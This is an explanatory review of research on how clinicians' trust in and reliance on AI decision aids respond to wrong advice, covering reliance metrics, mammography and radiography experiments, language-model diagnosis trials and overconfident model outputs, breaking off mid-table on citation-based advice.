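# How clinicians' trust in AI decision aids responds to errors and expert input

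## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

An AI decision aid is software that offers clinicians a diagnosis, finding, risk score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, pharmacies and general practices use these aids to read scans, check prescriptions and suggest diagnoses. Some of the output is wrong, and much of the research on clinicians' trust in these aids is about how errors affect that trust.

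*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, tested how wrong AI results affect radiologists' readings of chest radiographs. On eight disease-free cases, radiologists raised a false alarm in 51.4% of readings without AI. When the software wrongly labeled the same cases abnormal, the figure rose to 86.0% in the version of the experiment with the largest effect. Eight cases allow only a rough estimate, and the images were hard ones, since radiologists misread them about half the time without AI. Other clinicians can face the same difficulty when their own judgment conflicts with the AI's and nothing on the screen shows which is right. The questions are how clinicians choose when the advice is wrong, how noticing an error affects their trust, and whether a second opinion or an expert's approval can restore that trust.

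Four kinds of decision aid recur in the research. Image readers mark suspicious areas on a scan or skin photograph, or give the whole image a probability of disease. Medication checkers compare a prescription or a dispensed drug with what the patient should receive. Risk alerts calculate the chance of an event such as sepsis from the patient's record and interrupt the clinician when it passes a threshold. Language models answer a written question with a list of diagnoses or a treatment plan, in fluent prose and sometimes with citations. The evidence covers these tools unevenly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians published by May 2025. The task was diagnosis in 36 studies, prescribing in three and triage or risk assessment in three. Only three of the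 45 used a language model.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance an action

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition they take from older research on automation. For a clinician, that means believing that the tool will help when the diagnosis is in doubt. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Reliance is whether the clinician follows the advice, rejects it or uses part of it, which an observer can record without asking the clinician.

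Clinicians' trust in a tool does not always match their reliance on it. A pharmacist whose medication checker has raised false alarms all week may distrust it but still hold back the next prescription it flags, because a call to the prescriber takes two minutes and a missed interaction could harm the patient. A radiologist may rate his software highly and overrule it on one scan because he recognises the shadow it has marked as an old scar. Schemmer and colleagues give the everyday example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

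Ratings predict behaviour, but loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they took its recommendation, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some participants also saw highlighting on the words behind the AI's verdict. When the participant was wrong and the AI was right, this group adopted the correction in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% in the group without highlighting, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.40 with highlighting and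 4.45 without. Judging hotel reviews is very different from clinical work, and most of the research behind these concepts has a similar limitation, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers.

Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) defines calibration as a match between a user's perception of a system's capability and its actual performance. A clinician can meet this definition by knowing that a tool errs in 15 cases out of 100, yet still not know which advice to reject. Schemmer and colleagues add that if a tool's errors follow no pattern a person could spot, the best policy is to always follow it when it is more accurate than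 the person on average, and never when it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors are recognisable, as when an image-reading tool regularly mistakes the crossing of two ribs for a nodule.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to accept its errors. Fike and colleagues describe it as deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Raees and Papangelis attribute excessive reliance to complacency or a belief that the system is superior, and insufficient reliance to confidence in one's own ability or a settled view that the system's advice is inferior. Both tendencies reduce accuracy, and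 a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a warning that makes clinicians reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more good advice.

Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which the clinician does something wrong because the tool advised it, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no warning appeared, as when a doctor misses a dangerous drug combination that the medication checker did not flag. An experiment can measure errors of omission only if some cases contain a problem that the tool does not flag.

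A tool makes a false positive error when it reports disease or danger that is absent, and a false negative error when it misses disease or danger that is present. False positives tend to lead clinicians to act when they shouldn't (an error of commission), and false negatives tend to lead them not to act when they should (an error of omission), although a clinician who checks independently may make neither error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that physicians typically weigh false positives and false negatives differently because their consequences differ. A false alarm on a chest radiograph may lead to a further scan and some anxious days for the patient, while a missed tumour continues to grow. A tool's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm its errors could do.

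### The four combinations of right and wrong

A clinician who forms a judgement and then sees the tool's output is in one of four situations.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right at first** | True confirmation | False conflict |
| **Clinician wrong at first** | True conflict | False confirmation |

The terms "false conflict" and "false confirmation" come from Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which builds on an earlier grid by Jussupow and colleagues. A radiologist who correctly reads a scan as normal and then sees the AI label it abnormal is in a false conflict. If she had wrongly suspected a tumour, the same label would have been a false confirmation. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) regard errors that follow false confirmation as extremely hard to detect, and liken them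 to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief. Unlike a conflict, agreement gives the clinician no reason to look again.

Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024), in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, applied these terms to an experiment in which 109 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first unaided and later with an explainable AI, which shows reasons for its output. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), who were part of the team behind that experiment, separated the situation from the error in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*. In a false conflict, the clinician may keep the correct diagnosis or abandon it, and only abandoning it is a false conflict error. Their scheme has eight outcomes, with two possible responses in each of four situations. *Clinical usability of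 an explainable AI decision support tool* has since used it for cancer doctors.

Of the 1,508 diagnoses counted in the reply, clinician and AI were both right in 853 and both wrong in 150. Only the AI was right in 359, and only the clinician in 146. False confirmation (both wrong) was thus about as common as false conflict (only the clinician right), and the clinician's diagnosis stayed wrong in 131 of the 150 false confirmations. In 58 of the cases where both were right, the clinician then switched to a wrong diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suspect that unrealistic explanations caused these switches. But the readings were at least two weeks apart, so some switches may only reflect a clinician seeing the same lesion differently on another day.

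Rosenbacke acknowledges that the grid assumes a known truth and a yes-or-no answer, but in medicine the answer is often "maybe", and patients with several diseases at once may never receive a definitive diagnosis. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with an established answer, such as a biopsy result, so their findings apply best to cases where the correct answer can eventually be known.

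### Scoring reliance

Suppose a study records only that a doctor's final answer matched the tool's. The doctor may have followed the advice, or may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues require a first answer without the tool, followed by the advice and then a final answer. They score only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct:

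RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases in which the clinician adopts the tool's correct advice ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the tool right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases in which the clinician keeps the correct answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first right and the tool wrong

RAIR is the success rate in true conflicts, and RSR is the success rate in false conflicts. If reliance were perfectly calibrated, both would be 100%.

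An invented example shows the arithmetic. A clinician judges 100 cases and changes no answer that the tool's output supports.

| Situation | Cases | What the clinician does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | Keeps all 70 answers | 70 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | Resists the wrong advice in 6 | 6 |
| Only the tool right | 15 | Adopts the correct advice in 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps all 5 answers | 0 |
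| Total | 100 | | 85 |

RAIR is 9 ÷ 15 and RSR is 6 ÷ 10, so both are 60%. Final accuracy is 85%, compared with 80% for the clinician unaided and 95% for a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad. Even that clinician would get the last five cases wrong, because neither the clinician nor the AI had the right answer.

With the five-point gain, the clinician was right in 85 cases, the same number as the tool alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when clinician and tool together beat both the clinician alone and the tool alone, so this clinician falls short. A colleague who copied every output would also reach 85%, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. A colleague who ignored the tool would reach 80%, with a RAIR of zero and an RSR of 100%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*,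 identify a high RAIR with an RSR near zero as the pattern that automation bias would produce; the 46 physicians in their study scored about 64% on both measures.

Other common scores also combine helpful and harmful reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements where the user switches to the system's answer. The clinician in the example switches in 13 of 25 disagreements, or 52%, nine times for the better and four times for the worse. Someone who switched three times for the better and ten times for the worse would have the same switch fraction but an accuracy of 73%. Yet among the 18 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured what clinicians did with advice, eight used agreement and seven used switching, while two measured agreement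 with wrong advice specifically. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so there is little direct evidence on how a clinician's trust relates to the quality of their reliance.

RAIR and RSR both leave out every case in which clinician and tool agree, so they don't measure false confirmation. A study that reports only these two figures can therefore miss a large share of the errors. RSR also tends to be based on few cases, since a good tool is seldom wrong when the clinician is right. In the example, resisting one more wrong answer would raise RSR by ten points.

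### Vignettes, reader studies and field studies

Researchers can get around the shortage of errors by planting them in a vignette study, where clinicians respond to described or pictured cases, often in an online survey, with advice that the researchers may have written. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, for example, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI information, some of it deliberately wrong. Because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong and how it looks, they can attribute a change in the answers to the error itself. The design is less suited to showing how often such changes happen in practice, because no patient is at risk, no other patients are waiting, and the researchers set the error rate. Twelve of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used simulated AI of this kind.

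In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images or questions with known answers, with and without the tool. The task is closer to daily work, and the tool is often a real one, so it makes the kinds of mistakes such software makes. Chanda and colleagues showed physicians the advice straight after their first answer, which makes it easier to attribute any revision to the advice but may also lead people to defend the answer they have just given. The melanoma experiment left at least two weeks between readings, which reduces the influence of the first answer but makes the tool's effect harder to separate from ordinary inconsistency. In both designs, participants know they are in a study and probably look more carefully than they would at the end of a shift.

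Field studies follow clinicians who use a tool on their own patients, and only they can show how workload, responsibility and long familiarity with the tool affect reliance. They can also measure patient outcomes, which matter most. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, so patients fared no differently. But clinics seldom record the doctor's judgement before the advice appears, and the true diagnosis may emerge months later or never, so RAIR and RSR are usually impossible to calculate. Field studies are also scarce. Of the 45 studies in the review, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and two in real clinical environments. The reviewers excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, which may have removed some small trials in clinics.

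## How wrong advice changes clinicians' decisions

Clinicians make worse decisions when a decision aid gives them wrong advice and they have no warning that it is wrong. In Jackson and colleagues' review, performance fell in nine of ten studies that looked for this effect. Even so, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones and rated them as less useful. The size of the fall varies widely between experiments, partly because researchers introduced different kinds of error and compared performance against different baselines.

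### Wrong categories in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Clinicians use the rating to help decide whether a woman returns to routine screening or has a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had supplied but the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI system.

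The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would find the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
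|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, yet its members gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he had expected wrong advice to sway the less experienced readers, but was surprised by its effect on the highly experienced ones.

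The figures of about 80% are the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their accuracy when reading unaided. The experiment compared correct suggestions only with incorrect ones, so it is unknown how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice misleading. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, for example, correct suggestions would have added 20 points and incorrect ones would have taken away 40.

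The use of a simulated tool also limits what the experiment can show. Real software makes some errors so crude that any radiologist would dismiss them, and others on ambiguous images where the radiologist is also unsure. Suggestions that researchers have made wrong on purpose may be more or less persuasive than typical software errors. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, not as an estimate of how often it would mislead them in routine screening. The ratings also had no consequences for any patient.

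The tool was wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms, an error rate Sánchez considers far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy over all 40 works out at about 62%. If they had responded in the same way to a tool that was wrong in one case out of 20, their accuracy would have been about 77%. But each rare error might do more damage than the experiment suggests, because radiologists would have fewer chances to become suspicious and an error after months of good advice could catch them off guard.

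However, some tools in use have performed worse than the simulated one. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk alert, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the model works across a population.

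### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A radiologist can question a wrong rating shown on the screen. But when the software overlooks a tumour, the radiologist has no specific claim to check and must find the tumour without help.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in 14 others. It was right about the remaining 32, marking 26 cancers and leaving six normal mammograms unmarked.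 Pathology results or three years of follow-up established the right answers.

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers found a median of 71% (ten) unaided and 39% (five or six) with AI.

By contrast, readers did better with the software on the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives an example. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on a normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did so when the image carried three AI prompts with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured them. In the lung cancer pilot study, however, wrong AI results led radiologists to raise more false alarms, perhaps because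 a plain verdict is harder to dismiss than a mark with a low score.

Both changes in the mammography study could have occurred because readers became less willing to recall women for further tests, which would lead them to miss more cancers and also clear more healthy cases. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of reading the set a second time. The eye tracking gives some reason to attribute the changes to the AI. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues say that readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, which the researchers interpret as reduced search effort. On the false alarms, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it,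 which they interpret as a quicker and more superficial review of the prompts.

These differences in gaze are small, about 6% and 4%, whereas the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. A count of pauses per second also can't show whether readers' eyes skipped the tumour or rested on it before they judged it harmless. Readers need to search more thoroughly if they skipped the tumour, but give less weight to the software not flagging it if they saw it and dismissed it.

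Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false prompts. Lowering the threshold for a prompt would do this, but it would normally produce more prompts, and prompts take time. Median reading time in the study was 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more. The researchers therefore want fewer misses without extra prompts, which requires more accurate software, not just a different setting. They acknowledge that they tested one company's product, had few normal cases without prompts, and recruited readers with little experience of using AI.

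Of the two mammography experiments, only Taib and colleagues' compared each reader's performance on the same cases with and without AI, so its 32-point fall is a loss from what the readers could do alone. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't show that loss, but it had more readers and could compare levels of experience. The errors also differed, since a wrong BI-RADS suggestion can lead a radiologist to adopt a particular wrong answer, while an unmarked tumour can lead the reader to overlook it. Both experiments used far more errors than would be expected in a screening programme, and in Taib and colleagues' set the software was wrong in 28 of 60 cases.

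Neither experiment can therefore show whether AI makes screening better or worse overall. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Radiologists may still have missed some tumours because the AI did not mark them, but the extra cancers found outnumbered any missed this way.

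### Changed answers in radiography

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, observed how 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones changed their answers after seeing AI output. Each participant judged whether anything was abnormal in three examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21 that showed fingers, hands, wrists and other parts of the arm. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. They could revise their answer after the heatmap and again after the verdict.

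The AI had performed well on laboratory test images but poorly on these hospital images, getting 12 of the 21 examinations right. The participants' initial accuracy was no better, averaging 52%. They took part during the pandemic in 2021, mostly on home computers and phones, without the high-quality monitors that hospitals use for reporting.

Students reported changing their minds more often than qualified radiographers did, in 23.5% of responses after the heatmap (versus 14.3%) and 32.7% after the verdict (versus 19.3%). In another 27.0% of responses after the verdict, students said they had reconsidered their answer but kept it, about twice the radiographers' 12.9%. Rainey and colleagues then compared the actual answers to see whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

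| | AI right: accuracy before and after | AI wrong: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiments, and they are based on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. For the participants as a whole, the gain with correct advice was statistically significant, but the loss with wrong advice was not. The overall difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers was not significant either.

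Participants' average accuracy rose from 52% to 61% with the AI's advice, even though the AI was right only 57% of the time. It helped that the AI tended to be right on the examinations they found harder. Before they saw any advice, their accuracy was 49% on the examinations that the AI got right and 62% on those it got wrong. An equally accurate AI would have helped less if it had been right mainly on images that participants could already read.

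Each participant answered before seeing any advice, so the study comes closer than the mammography experiments to the test that Schemmer and colleagues recommend. But Rainey and colleagues report the net change in accuracy for each group, which combines people who abandoned a right answer with people who corrected a wrong one. A loss of 9.6 points could mean that a few students accepted bad advice, or that more did and other students' corrections partly offset their mistakes. In a yes-or-no task, wrong advice also matches the answer of any participant who started out wrong. The figures for wrong advice therefore include these false confirmations, in which the AI reinforced an existing mistake.

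### Flawed advice from a language model

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot again. But a language model's diagnosis comes in fluent prose, and Sánchez argues that checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would notice errors in a language model's advice. They reported the trial in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and NEJM AI published it in 2026. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half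 the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Consulting the model was optional, so the physicians could have avoided its errors. About 70% consulted it, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, an NEJM Clinician summary for practising doctors.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 73.3% in the group given flawed recommendations and 84.9% in the control group, which was given error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5% with error-free ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

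The average difference of 14 points includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points. But like Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the trial compares bad advice with good advice. The control group also had the model's help, so the trial does not show whether physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have with no model.

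Every physician in the trial had taken the course, and Sánchez points out that without an untrained group there is no way to tell whether it reduced the harm from wrong advice. Even after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation, wrong advice still had a substantial effect on these physicians' decisions. In the few studies of AI knowledge that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, participants who knew more about AI made decisions that were no better than those of other participants, or were worse.

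Physicians do not always adopt a language model's advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stayed attached to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. Qazi and colleagues' trial used recommendations prepared in advance, so participants did not need to write a good prompt. This may have made both sound and flawed advice easier to adopt.

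### Whether experience protects

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 examined expertise, more than any other factor. Experts trusted AI less than non-experts, or found it less helpful, in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. They followed its recommendations less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship. Only two studies reported specifically that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

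General scepticism about AI advice makes clinicians more likely to keep a right answer when the advice is wrong (relative self-reliance), but less likely to give up a wrong answer when the advice is right (relative AI reliance). Being able to tell good advice from bad improves both. Experts might therefore seem to be better judges of AI output when they are only harder to persuade.

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far more often than the inexperienced ones, and did slightly better when the suggestions were right. This may simply be because experienced radiologists know the correct rating more often, so they can reach it whether or not the suggestion agrees. They may also be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but to separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed each radiologist's rating before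 the suggestion appeared.

Rainey and colleagues recorded participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. Qualified radiographers changed their answers less often than students did. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy less, and correct advice improved it slightly more. This is consistent with the radiographers being better at judging when to switch, though the groups were small. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, rating it 3.0 out of 5 after each examination, compared with the students' 3.5. By the end of the study, both groups' ratings had fallen by 0.7 points, even though the advice had improved their answers on balance.

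Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts' lower trust may be reasonable for them as a group. Someone who is already right most of the time has less to gain from a tool than a beginner does, and more to lose by following its mistakes. The measured benefits only partly support this. Six studies found that AI helped non-experts more, two that it helped experts more, and nine that both groups improved about equally.

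Even if clinicians' average level of trust in AI is sensible, that does little to protect a patient when the advice is wrong. Jackson and colleagues conclude that individual clinicians, regardless of experience, often could not reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Those who kept their own answer were often simply more confident. Participants with low confidence in their first decision switched to the AI's answer more readily, and those with high self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. Keeping their own answer helps when confident clinicians are right, but it leaves their mistake in place when they are wrong and the AI is correct.

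Distrusting AI in particular may also protect clinicians less than it seems to. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The problem may be how people take advice when they are unsure, which scepticism about computers would not fix. Time pressure probably makes it worse. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians who had to hurry did worse unaided but recovered their normal performance with AI because they relied on it more. This helps when the tool is right, but hurried clinicians have less time to catch its errors.

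Missing marks misled the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, despite their median of 14 years' experience. When they used the software, they found little more than half as many of the cancers it missed as they had found alone. They were experts in mammography but new to working with AI. More practice might help them learn where the software fails, but it might also make them complacent. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might not notice if its performance changed after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, so that detecting such a change does not depend on individual readers.

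## Errors stated with confidence

Clinicians who cannot judge advice from the case itself may rely on how certain the advice appears. This works only if wrong advice appears less certain than right advice. A confident error is a wrong output presented as certain, such as a scan labelled normal at 98% confidence when it shows a tumour, or a mistaken diagnosis with a textbook passage attached. Leading AI models make many such errors on hard cases. In several experiments, people followed wrong advice more often when it came with a persuasive reason or source.

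### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

A tool's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the tool is right. Suppose an image reader gives 100 diagnoses, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. If its confidence is calibrated, about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. About 20 of the 25 errors are then in the 60% group, so a radiologist with limited time knows to check that group first. Another tool might also be right 75 times in 100 but state 95% confidence every time. Its scores are 20 points too high, and because they are all the same, they don't help the radiologist find the errors.

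If the overconfident tool instead showed 75% confidence for every answer, it would be calibrated, but the radiologist still couldn't tell which 25 answers to doubt. To help with individual cases, its confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

A score is the easiest signal of confidence to check, because anyone with the results of enough cases can compare them with the scores. Clinicians may also respond to tone, since "this is a melanoma" sounds surer than "this could be a melanoma". An aid can explain its answer in words or with a heatmap over the image, and it can cite a guideline, textbook or article that is supposed to support the answer. Tone, explanations and citations can all be as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one. People who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, which warns the listener. But a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis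 as fluently as a correct one, as Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*.

### Confident wrong answers in radiology

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) to test whether AI models recognise when they should leave a diagnosis to a radiologist. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. Each model rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

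The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case. A model that was right on 120 cases and fully confident on all 200 would score 1,200 minus 800, or 400. If it instead replied "I don't know" to half of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would score 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap came largely from misplaced confidence, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to hand over to a radiologist.

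The models' accuracy has improved quickly. On the first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), released in September 2025, radiologists were right in 83% of cases and the best model in about 30%. By November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) had reported 51% for Gemini and 45% for radiology trainees in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The results of RadLE 2.0 suggest that the models' ability to judge their own answers has not improved as quickly.

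The cases are hard, and even radiologists scored less than half the maximum, so confident errors are probably rarer on everyday scans. The models also worked alone. Researchers have to show the answers to clinicians to learn whether the models' confidence misleads them.

### Persuasive reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans with the help of a language model, which gave a diagnosis and reasons for it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which was published in *Radiology* in August 2026. In one setup, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%. Because the setups used different models, the written descriptions may account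 for only part of this gap.

The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a reader accepts 20% of wrong suggestions, the odds of accepting one are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when another variable increases. A ratio above 1 means the event becomes more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it becomes less likely.

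Higher-quality reasoning made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 1.71). If they would otherwise accept 20% of wrong suggestions, they would accept about 30%. Better reasoning also made them less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce the same 20% to about 12%. Readers who were more confident in their own judgement also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80).

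Two cases show that a well-explained answer from the model can mislead readers as well as correct them. In the first, the lump in a 50-year-old woman's chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and its clear account of the scan scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted this diagnosis. In the second, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five chose the correct diagnosis after seeing the model's well-argued answer, which scored 5 out of 5.

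The study also measured how well readers used the advice overall, and found odds ratios of 3.82 for the model's confidence and 2.06 for the reader's expertise. These ratios don't show that confidence matters more than expertise, because the size of an odds ratio depends on the units used to measure each factor. High confidence probably helped because confident suggestions were more often correct. Confidence had a weaker effect among experts.

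### Citations that seem to support the answer

Unlike a fluent explanation, a citation appears to give clinicians a source they can read. Chanda and colleagues tested whether physicians could use citations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant passages to a language model and shows them beside the model's answer. The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

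Across the 736 responses, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. But how much they relied on CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported its answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
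| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted the correct answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the correct answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

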